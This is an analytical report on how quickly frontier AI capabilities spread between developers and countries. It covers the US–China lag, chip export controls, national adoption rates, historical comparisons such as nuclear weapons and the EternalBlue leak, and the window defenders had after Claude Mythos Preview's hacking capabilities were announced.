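Whether ten weeks counts as near-simultaneous depends on how long the response takes. A software company that can repair a flaw in two weeks can do so before a second developer is able to find the same flaw. But ten weeks makes little difference to a government that needs a year to write a rule. That government should expect at least two or three companies to have the capability by the time the rule takes effect.

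The leading developers have reached new capabilities at nearly the same time, in this sense, when those capabilities came from improving methods they all already had. Most of the progress on the index since the end of 2024 has come from such improvements. The developers involved have usually been OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and every model that led the index was American, according to Epoch AI.

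Rivals have taken longer to catch up when the first developer used a new method or trained at a new scale. OpenAI led by several months with the first reasoning models and by nearly a year with GPT-4. Developers outside the leading group also lag behind it, even on ordinary improvements, though Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests that this may be changing. In the September edition, Moonshot was the third developer to reach 155 points, about four weeks before Google.

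Nobody can tell on the day of a release how long the new lead will last. Since March 2023, only GPT-4's lead has lasted almost a year, so a plan that needs rivals to stay about a year behind depends on a lead that has occurred only once.

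## Does a capability reach every country at the same time?

People in most countries can use a new AI capability on the day its developer releases it, but very few countries have a company that could build it. American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese companies have usually needed six to eight months to match them. Actual use is the most uneven, with some countries using AI about twenty times as much per person as others. Access matters most for misuse. Because China's best models are mostly downloadable, when anyone in the world can use a capability without supervision depends largely on how long Chinese developers take to catch up.

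### How far behind China's developers are

The most common estimate is that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), a policy paper from an American think tank, used this estimate to predict when Chinese models would match particular American ones. Epoch AI found the same average for 2023 to 2025. Its day-by-day count was like the one it uses for open-weight models, except that it treated scores within one ECI point as equal.

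The gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in early 2024, because no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until that May. It was long again in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used its own set of 16 benchmarks to place 35 models on a single scale, much as Epoch does. It then fitted one trend line to the best American models and another to the best Chinese ones, and the lines were about eight months apart. The table adds two comparisons based on Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. Both comparisons measure the time from the first American model at a given level to the first Chinese one.

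| Measurement | Chinese model | American model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's scores, 150 points | GLM-5.1 (April 2026) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months |
| Epoch AI's scores, 155 points | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 7 months |
| CAISI, general ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
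| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |

DeepSeek's own figures suggest a much shorter gap. They show V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. CAISI included tests that DeepSeek had not reported, and V4 Pro did worse on them. It scored 44% on PortBench, the private software test, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs America's export controls, so it isn't neutral. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on a science test to check that it was running the model properly.

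Estimates disagree partly because they handle the months between releases differently, as with the two counts for Kimi K2.6. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 prefers smooth trend lines like CAISI's, which are less sensitive to the date of a single release but can hide a sudden jump.

Rankings change much more than the results of any of these methods. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because several American companies had released new models, so a country can drop six places in two months while staying the same number of months behind.

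### The gap in hacking

In spring 2026, IAPS applied the seven-month figure to hacking and projected that Chinese models could match Claude Opus 4.6 by September and Claude Mythos Preview by November, "or sooner". GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in June, three months earlier than projected.

Kimi K3 shows that the answer also depends on how reliably a model must succeed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, so by that measure Kimi K3 was about five months behind. But Kimi K3 also finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it, had done so in three attempts out of ten, and Anthropic had announced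 it only 100 days earlier.

Kimi K3 was much further behind on ExploitBench, the browser-attack test. UK AISI and CAISI found that in 41 tasks it never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious result an attacker can achieve. The strongest American models did so in about 20 of them. A government asking how far China lags in hacking could therefore be told three months, five months or "not there yet", all based on the same model.

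### Europe and everyone else

Europe's position depends on how one assigns companies to countries. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom because the lab has its headquarters in London and an American owner. By that count, Britain shares credit for some of the world's best models.

Mistral AI, in France, is the best-known European-owned developer. Its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 points. That was 12 points below o3, which had come out three weeks earlier, and more than four points below DeepSeek-R1, which was over three months old. OpenAI's o1-preview had reached about the same level in September 2024, so Mistral was about eight months behind the first American model at that level. This comparison relies on one older model whose score has a wide range of error (125 to 136), so it is weak evidence of where Mistral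 stands now.

Most governments have no leading developer within their borders, so no company under their laws can warn them about a new model before its release. They must learn about it from a foreign company, an ally or the news.

### What the chip controls restrict

The American government has tried since October 2022 to keep China from buying the most advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which decides what exports need a licence, extended the original restrictions a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

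The policy changed direction several times in 2025 and 2026. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips worldwide and to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. In April 2025, the administration began requiring licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits, and in July it said it would grant them.

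In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed the rules for selling certain more powerful chips to China. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence, but now it would judge each application separately. The conditions published in the Federal Register cap a product's shipments to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. Buyers also have to screen their own customers, so that a company barred from buying the chips can't use them over the internet.

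A Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country. BIS had earlier advised that its rules didn't cover selling computing time, because this service transferred nothing physical or technical to the customer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In November 2026, BIS issued a rule to close this route (BIS, 2026).

The new rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit can also apply to chips that are already installed, and linked data centres count together towards it. Separately, the rule requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of resale, with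 an exception for some American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 November, so the rule is too recent to have affected any of the gaps above.

The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A company that rented 750 H100s and ran them at 40% of their top speed would need more than seven months to do the computing that Epoch AI estimates went into training Kimi K2.5. A large training run normally takes about three months. The limit would make it hard to train a leading model on rented chips without a licence, but it leaves plenty of computing power for experiments or for running a finished model.

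### How much of the gap the controls explain

A shortage of computing power could, in theory, explain the whole gap. If a Chinese developer has a tenth of the leader's computing power, the earlier formula gives a catch-up lag of ten months when efficiency improves 16-fold a year and seven months when it improves 60-fold. The measured gaps of six to eight months are close to these estimates.

Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that chips and memory hold China back, and that its supposed advantages elsewhere make little difference. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but a company can't turn power into computing without chips. China's large population doesn't give its developers much better data, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the web and the biggest Chinese platforms don't share their content. Of 100 Chinese-born AI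 researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

These facts rebut the claim that China is about to overtake America, but they don't show that chips are the only constraint. Qian also reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and that Chinese suppliers of specialised training data are at an early stage. Both limits would slow Chinese developers even if they could buy any chip.

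A lack of money has also held back Chinese developers. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, far too little to pay for a frontier training cluster even without export controls. But by July 2026, investors valued the company at about $65 billion, roughly ten times its value in January. As Chinese developers find it easier to raise money, export controls should matter more. In an early sign of this, Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai had a delay linked to its access to chips.

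The history of the gap is hard to use as evidence for or against the controls. Chinese developers went from 14 months behind to as little as four while the controls were in force, but without the controls they might have caught up completely. Companies also train on chips they bought a year or two earlier, in some cases before the rules tightened, and some have rented chips abroad. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities taken from American models. If that is right, distillation has hidden part of the controls' effect, because Chinese developers would be further behind without it.

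The same formula gives a rough estimate of what the controls can achieve. At the 16-fold rate, tightening them enough to halve Chinese developers' computing power would give everyone else about three more months to prepare. That gain may shrink if Chinese chips improve. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips, and American rules can't restrict a developer's chip supply once it no longer needs American chips.

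Chips also matter after training. IAPS notes that raising a model's token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved its performance in simulated attacks by up to 59%. A state with few chips can therefore have a capable model but be unable to run it against thousands of targets at once.

### Access on the first day

A developer can offer its model in a country without building or shipping anything there. Once a hosted service opens, people can sign up within minutes if the company and their local network allow it. Open weights spread even more easily. CAISI, an American government agency, could test the Chinese developer Z.ai's GLM-5.2 without using the company's own service. A student in Nairobi with the money to rent the servers had the same access to the model.

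Some countries have to wait. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, and the Chinese government blocks many foreign websites. Companies have also held products back because of local law. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023 but did not offer it in the European Union until July, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator.

These barriers delay ordinary customers much more than determined ones. Chinese developers used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. In 2025, hackers working for the Chinese state used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of an operation, according to IAPS. A regional block can make such use riskier and more expensive, and the developer can close the accounts it finds, but a block can't reliably keep a capability out of a country.

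A restricted release works better because it keeps out almost everyone. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to a group of mostly large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations. The British government's AI Security Institute could also test the model. But IAPS found no sign that the group included Siemens, Rockwell or Schneider Electric, whose equipment runs power grids and water plants in many countries. Restricting access by organisation can leave a country's defenders without a model even though the country's software is as exposed as everyone else's.

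No export rule now requires a licence specifically for sending a closed model's weights abroad. The Biden-era rule would have required one, but the November 2026 rule formally removed that requirement, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The Biden-era rule would not have affected the spread of open models, because it exempted published weights.

### Who actually uses AI

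Microsoft publishes one of the broadest comparisons of AI use between countries. *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) draws on anonymous data about the use of AI products from devices that run Microsoft software, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. It estimates that 16.3% of the world's people used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1% in the first half. Among working-age people, the share was 24.7% in the global North and 14.1% in the global South. It was 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 28% in the United States, which ranked 24th despite having built the leading models.

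Anthropic's September 2025 *Economic Index* report compares how much countries use its product, Claude. It divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. Singapore scored 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. A country with 1% higher income per person had a score about 0.7% higher.

Both measures have limitations. Microsoft has to estimate activity on phones and computers that don't run its software, and it counts a person who tried a chatbot once the same as one who uses it all day. Anthropic's measure covers only one product, which is expensive for people in poor countries and isn't sold in China. Still, both show higher use in richer countries, even among countries that got access on the same day.

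Usage figures also don't show which country's models people depend on. Microsoft found that DeepSeek was two to four times as popular in Africa as in other regions, helped by its free service. The House Homeland Security Committee says Chinese open-weight models are also common in the United States and that much of this use is hard to track. Companies can build products on downloaded weights without telling anyone, so official figures probably miss some of the fastest-growing uses.

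### The case that adoption is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society will have much more time to respond than the pace of new models suggests. They treat inventing a method, using it in products and adopting those products as separate steps. Models may improve every few months, but organisations have to change their work, train their staff and learn where the product fails. In hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can do serious harm, rules and caution slow adoption further, often by decades. Factory owners took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors because they first had to rebuild their factories around the new source of power.

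They also warn against measuring change by the number of users. By late 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but the survey behind that figure implied that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

The argument is convincing for effects that require most organisations to change, such as large job losses. It doesn't apply to an attack, which needs only one capable user, however little the target country has adopted AI. In early 2026, a single attacker reportedly used AI in a campaign against nine Mexican government organisations. In under two months, the attacker broke into hundreds of internal servers and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records, according to IAPS.

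Slow adoption can make misuse more dangerous, since defenders are mostly organisations and, as Toner pointed out, a lone attacker can act much sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't claim that slow adoption protects against misuse, want to strengthen defences outside the model, such as email filters and software security, but these spread only as fast as organisations install them.

### Which kind of spread matters for which risk

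For hacking, fraud and other misuse, the response window closes when people first get access to a capability that no developer can withdraw, wherever the model was built. The best downloadable models are mostly Chinese, so the time China takes to match a new capability also delays unsupervised access everywhere else. The window is roughly six to eight months for general ability and four to seven for hacking, and it closes at the same time in every country, however many people there use AI. If an American company released its best model openly, China's lag would no longer delay that access.

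In military competition and other rivalry between states, the ability to build models and the chips to run them at scale matter more than access to models, because a state that can only rent or download a model depends on what others choose to offer. The published gaps between countries are less reliable here because they cover only released models.

How soon AI affects a country's jobs, schools and dependence on foreign suppliers depends on how quickly people there start using it, and in most cases governments have years to respond. A labour ministry in Singapore should expect to need its policies well before one in Nigeria does. A ministry responsible for network security can't rely on slow adoption at home to give it more time, because its systems are open to attackers from countries where AI is already in daily use.

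## Is near-simultaneous spread general among fast-moving technologies?

Near-simultaneous spread is common among fast-moving technologies but not universal. New products now attract competitors and reach other countries much sooner than they did a century ago. But nuclear weapons, chip-making machines and reusable rockets improved quickly while only one or a few producers could make them. Lags tend to be short when the necessary information is easy to copy, the other inputs are cheap and many rivals are already prepared. These conditions apply most to published model weights and least to the use of AI in large organisations.

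### Two meanings of "fast-moving"

People call a technology fast-moving either because its best version improves quickly or because many users get it quickly. The internet is often called fast-moving for the second reason. In that sense, the claim that fast-moving technologies spread fast is true by definition and doesn't help predict how AI will spread. A fair test would pick technologies by how quickly they improved, then separately measure how long they took to spread.

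Faster improvement shortens the time by which a follower lags the leader, even if the gap in ability stays the same. Suppose a follower is always ten points behind the leader on some scale. It is a year behind if both gain ten points a year, but six months behind if both gain 20.

But the difference in ability may change. If the leader speeds up to 20 points a year and the follower continues at 10, the lag grows by a year every year. Fast progress therefore produces short lags only when whatever speeds up the leader also speeds up the followers.

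### Discoveries made more than once

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection. On the same day in February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers with the American patent office describing a telephone. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention becomes likely once its components exist. Once people had boats and steam engines, for instance, several inventors built steamboats.

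Another sociologist, Robert Merton, went further in 1961 and claimed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On his view, a discovery that only one person makes is the exception that needs explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a university blog post about his paper, gives the example of Henry Cavendish, who left many results unpublished that other scientists later discovered independently. Merton (1963) noted that people as different as lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had repeatedly noticed that multiple discoveries occur.

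These cases are good evidence that hiding a result doesn't stop others from finding it, but much weaker evidence about how soon they will. Cavendish worked out the relation now called Ohm's law in 1781, and Ohm published it in 1827. Newton developed calculus about ten years before Leibniz. A list of multiple discoveries mixes gaps of a day with gaps of decades, and only the short ones count as near-simultaneous.

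The list also can't show what share of discoveries are multiple, because Ogburn and Thomas collected only those that were. Suppose that each possible discovery has, on average, one person who would make it independently, and that the number varies at random (a Poisson distribution). Out of 1,000 possible discoveries, nobody makes 368, one person makes another 368, and two or more people make the remaining 264. Those 264 would make a longer list than Ogburn and Thomas's, even though 58% of the discoveries that anyone makes have only one discoverer.

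There is also a bias in the other direction, because once someone publishes a result, others working on it often stop, and their unfinished work leaves no record. Merton used this to argue that many apparently single discoveries were really multiple ones cut short. He was probably right about some of them, but the strong form of his claim is nearly impossible to refute, since anyone can explain a single discovery by supposing that unseen rivals gave up.

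In the chance model, multiple discoveries become more common as the number of capable people grows. If the average number of people who would make each discovery rises from one to three, the share of discoveries with more than one discoverer doubles from 42% to 84%. AI now has many well-funded teams working on the same problems, so it should produce many multiple discoveries even if no team copies another.

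### Competitors and leaks

Companies usually copy each other as well as make independent discoveries. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) studied 46 major product innovations in the United States. The average time between a product's commercial introduction and when competitors began to enter the market fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

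They attribute most of the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first company's cost advantage. Growing markets also left room for more sellers. If the interval had kept shrinking at the same average rate, it would have been about ten months by 2025. This is a rough projection from two averages, but it suggests that short lags in AI may partly continue a much older trend.

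The study has the same kind of selection problem as the lists of discoveries, because a product that nobody managed to copy has no time to first competitor to measure. Entering a market is also easier than matching the leader. A company that sells a poor imitation counts as an entrant, as would a company that released a weak chatbot soon after GPT-4.

Rivals can learn about a new technology well before they have a product of their own. In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to estimate how quickly rivals learn such information. They generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new one worked within about a year.

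*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure a later stage, when the information contributes to someone else's work. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. The average lag was about three years for science moving between universities, or between firms and universities.

The two methods measure different things, so the difference between one year and 4.8 years isn't an exact measure of how long firms take to use what they learn. But it fits the idea that learning how a rival's product works is only the first step. Science also spreads faster than technology, which supports the idea that openness speeds up the spread, because scientists compete to publish first while companies have reasons to keep technical details secret.

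### From one country to the next

The broadest historical evidence is on how technologies spread between countries. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. An earlier version of the paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), which describes the method and results in more detail, reports an average of 47 years.

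Comin and Hobijn inferred adoption dates from how a technology's use grew. In their model, use rises quickly after a technology arrives and then more slowly, so a country whose use is still rising steeply probably started late. They estimated the general pattern from American data and applied it to other countries. For steam and motor merchant ships, the method gave adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

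The method often fails, with nearly a third of the estimates implying that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented. Comin and Hobijn dropped these estimates and some imprecise ones, which left 836 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs.

In the remaining cases, newer technologies spread faster. The average lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. The trend was about the same before and after 1950, so it began long before the internet. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in lags and differences between countries for 18%, so the lag seems to depend more on the technology than on the country adopting it.

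Part of the trend may arise because the data end in 2003. Comin and Hobijn date the internet to 1983, so no country could have an internet lag of more than 20 years, while a lag for steamships could exceed two centuries. This limit can't easily explain the whole trend, because lags also fell among much older technologies that had plenty of time to spread.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the work to 25 technologies and separated when a technology arrives in a country from how heavily people there use it. The table gives some of the paper's estimates. An early country is at the 10th percentile of lags and a late country at the 90th. The last column compares average use with the Western level, after allowing for national income and different starting dates.

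| Technology (year of invention) | Lag in an early country | Lag in a late country | Average use compared with Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships (1788) | 21 years | 180 years | 75% |
| Telephone (1876) | 4 years | 92 years | 34% |
| Cars (1885) | 6 years | 65 years | 27% |
| Mobile phones (1973) | 11 years | 19 years | 48% |
| Internet (1983) | 3 years | 9 years | 47% |

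The adoption gap between an early and a late country fell from 159 years for ships to six years for the internet. But countries differed more in how heavily they used newer technologies. For each year later that a technology was invented, use in non-Western countries relative to Western countries fell by 0.5% on average. The decline wasn't steady. Relative use was higher for mobile phones and the internet, but still further from equal than it had been for ships.

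The samples favour technologies that spread widely. Comin and Mestieri started with data on 104 technologies and kept 25 that had good coverage of rich and poor countries and of the early years of use. These criteria would have excluded a weapon that only five countries could build. They then assumed that the 25 represented all technologies of the period.

Most countries imported the technologies in these studies. Nigeria could adopt mobile phones without being able to make the chips inside them. These lags are therefore a guide to how soon countries will use AI, not how soon they will be able to build a frontier model. The countries that adopted earlier technologies first are likely to be the first to use AI too. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries rank in a very similar order from one technology to the next.

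### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons improved very quickly at first. The first American hydrogen bomb, tested in 1952, was more than 400 times as powerful as the first atomic bomb, tested seven years earlier. The table shows when other countries first tested an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, and a two-stage hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to fuse light ones.

| Country | First atomic test | Years after the first | First two-stage hydrogen bomb test | Years after the first |
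|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | 0 | November 1952 | 0 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 | November 1955 | 3.1 |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | 7.2 | November 1957 | 5.0 |
| France | February 1960 | 14.6 | August 1968 | 15.8 |
| China | October 1964 | 19.3 | June 1967 | 14.6 |
| India | May 1974 | 28.8 | disputed claim, 1998 | – |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 52.9 | – | – |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 61.2 | claimed, 2017 | – |

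Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American programme, gave the Soviet Union excellent information about the design of the first American bomb, and Soviet engineers closely copied it. The stolen design saved them research, but they still needed four years to build their own bomb, mainly because they had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium.

As with AI models, the Soviet lag on hydrogen bombs depends on what counts as a match. In August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a bomb of a different design that got part of its energy from fusion. Counting that test would cut the lag from three years to nine months. The Soviet bomb was much less powerful than the American device, but unlike the American device, it was small enough for an aircraft to carry.

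Countries that built atomic bombs later didn't necessarily take longer to develop hydrogen bombs. China tested a hydrogen bomb 2.7 years after its first atomic test, overtaking France, which took 8.5 years. Technical difficulty doesn't fully explain the slow spread of nuclear weapons, because political choices also affected it. Sweden gave up its weapons programme, and several other rich countries could probably have built a bomb but didn't.

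### Cost and organisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a military innovation spreads slowly if it costs a lot or if armed forces have to reorganise to use it. Cost matters less when civilian industry already makes similar equipment. In his account, nuclear weapons were very expensive but needed relatively little reorganisation.

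Aircraft carriers required both money and organizational change. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and any navy could see what it was. By the Second World War, only Britain, the United States and Japan had large carrier forces. A navy had to pay for the ships and aircraft, train crews to operate them together and accept that battleships were no longer its most important vessels.

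Suicide bombing shows that organisational obstacles can slow the spread of a cheap tactic. Horowitz finds that newer militant groups adopted it more readily, while older ones with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not. The theory has its own circularity problem, because analysts may call an innovation organisationally difficult only after seeing who failed to adopt it. Horowitz partly avoids this by using features that an observer can check beforehand, such as a group's age.

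### A leaked exploit

EternalBlue, a program for breaking into Windows computers, spread within weeks. The National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, had developed it to exploit a flaw in how Windows computers shared files. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the program on 14 April.

WannaCry, a self-spreading program that encrypted files and demanded payment, used EternalBlue on 12 May, 28 days after the leak. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. NotPetya, a more destructive attack, followed on 27 June and also used EternalBlue. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

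The people behind these attacks could copy working code and fit it into their own, so they didn't have to rediscover the flaw, buy rare materials or build a large organisation. The fix was available 59 days before WannaCry, but many victims hadn't installed it.

The NSA had reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years before the leak. It was just as easy to copy during that time, but outsiders had no access to it. It also wasn't improving, so rapid progress doesn't explain its rapid spread. EternalBlue is an extreme case, since most software flaws never lead to an attack on this scale, but it shows how little time can pass between a leak and worldwide use.

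### Fast progress with few producers

Computer chips are the clearest case of fast progress without fast spread. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but the number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from about two dozen around 2000 to three: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Each new generation of factory cost more, and one company after another dropped out.

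Even fewer companies make the machines that print the finest patterns. ASML, a Dutch company, delivered its first prototypes using extreme ultraviolet light in 2006, and chipmakers were using later versions for large-scale production by 2019. Nikon and Canon, which once led the market for chip-printing machines, did not release a competing extreme ultraviolet machine. ASML's machines make the light by hitting tiny drops of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second, and focus it with some of the smoothest mirrors ever made.

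A rival that has read ASML's patents and scientific papers would still need suppliers that can make the parts and years of experience in getting the parts to work together. Export controls add to the delay, since the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell these machines to China.

Reusable rockets also stayed with one producer for a long time. SpaceX first landed the booster of an orbital rocket in December 2015, and anyone could watch the video. Blue Origin became the second company to do it almost ten years later, in November 2025. By then SpaceX had landed boosters hundreds of times. Seeing a rival succeed helped AI developers catch up on reasoning models, but rocket companies still needed years to build and test engines and boosters.

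In both industries, the products spread far more widely than the ability to make them. People around the world bought phones with the most advanced chips, and companies without a reusable rocket could pay SpaceX to launch their satellites.

### What makes lags short

The cases differ most in how easily a follower can copy the information it needs, how cheap the other inputs are, and how many followers already have the skills and equipment. The table compares the cases with different ways AI can spread.

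| What spreads | Information easy to copy? | Other inputs cheap? | Many prepared followers? | Time to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue after the leak | yes | yes | yes | 4 weeks to a worldwide attack |
| Hydrogen bombs | no | no | no | 3 years to the second country |
| Reusable boosters | partly | no | a few | 10 years to the second company |
| Ability to train a frontier AI model | partly | no | several | about 10 weeks to the second developer |
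| Published AI model weights | yes | mostly | yes | days |
| AI use throughout a large organisation | partly | no | few | years |

Cases chosen for contrast can't show how much each condition matters. But independent evidence supports two of the conditions. Agarwal and Gort found that easier transfer of knowledge shortened the time before competitors appeared, and Horowitz found that expensive weapons spread slowly. A better test would take many technologies with similar rates of improvement, record these conditions before any rival appeared, and compare how long rivals took to appear.

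AI capabilities spread between developers faster than the other cases in the table would suggest. Those cases point to a lag of years, because training a frontier model is very expensive and developers keep many methods secret. But high costs don't create a lag between the few companies that have already paid for chips and staff and are working on similar improvements. Most of these companies can also buy their chips, whereas a country that wanted a bomb usually had to make its own plutonium or enriched uranium.

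The short lags between AI developers may therefore not last. If training costs rise faster than rivals can raise money, they could drop out as chipmakers did, even while the best models improve quickly. But once a capability exists, falling training costs make it easier for other developers to match.

Model weights resemble EternalBlue more than a bomb. They are easy to copy, but they can stay in one place for a long time if their owner keeps them secure. When they spread can depend on one company's decision to publish them or on a single theft, and neither is predictable from trends in technical progress.

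A lone attacker can start using a new AI model almost at once, much as anyone can copy software, but a hospital or an army has to reorganise its work around the model, as navies did to adopt aircraft carriers. In Horowitz's theory, older organisations find such changes hardest, and many of the hospitals, utilities and government departments that have to defend themselves are old.

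## How much time did defenders have after Claude Mythos Preview?

Defenders had just under five months between Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the first open-weight model that could attack known software flaws about as well. Open-weight models were probably still behind at longer attacks in October 2026. Some software companies used the time to fix hundreds of flaws. By the autumn, though, an open-weight model could attack Firefox users through flaws whose fixes Mozilla had published but not yet delivered.

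### From the announcement to the open weights

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public, because it was unusually good at finding software flaws and building exploits (code or input that takes advantage of a flaw). Anthropic gave access to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers could use them. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom. Anthropic offered participants $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security work, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

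Attentive defenders could have started earlier. In February, Claude Opus 4.6, a model that anyone could pay to use, found 22 flaws in Firefox. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, and Anthropic said this equaled almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. About two weeks before the April announcement, Anthropic accidentally leaked a blog post about Mythos that warned of a coming wave of models whose attacks would outpace defenders.

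| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives it to partners | 0 |
| Later in April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 23 at most |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public | 63 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and offers it through its own service | 129 |
| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | 143 |
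| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 211 |

Other closed models caught up quickly. GPT-5.5 was close to an early version of Mythos Preview, though not to the stronger version Anthropic gave its partners. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had outscored Mythos Preview on the browser-attack test ExploitBench, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. OpenAI limited that model's strongest security functions to approved users.

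Z.ai also held back the weights of GLM-5.3. When it announced the model, it said it would wait two weeks before publishing them so that it could test and strengthen the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* describes a tiered programme that gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

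### How large the jump was

Mythos Preview was a much clearer advance in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a single score. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

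Some early comparisons made the two models look equal. Epoch AI says this was because some testers had the early version of Mythos Preview and because several benchmarks were so easy for both models that neither could score much higher.

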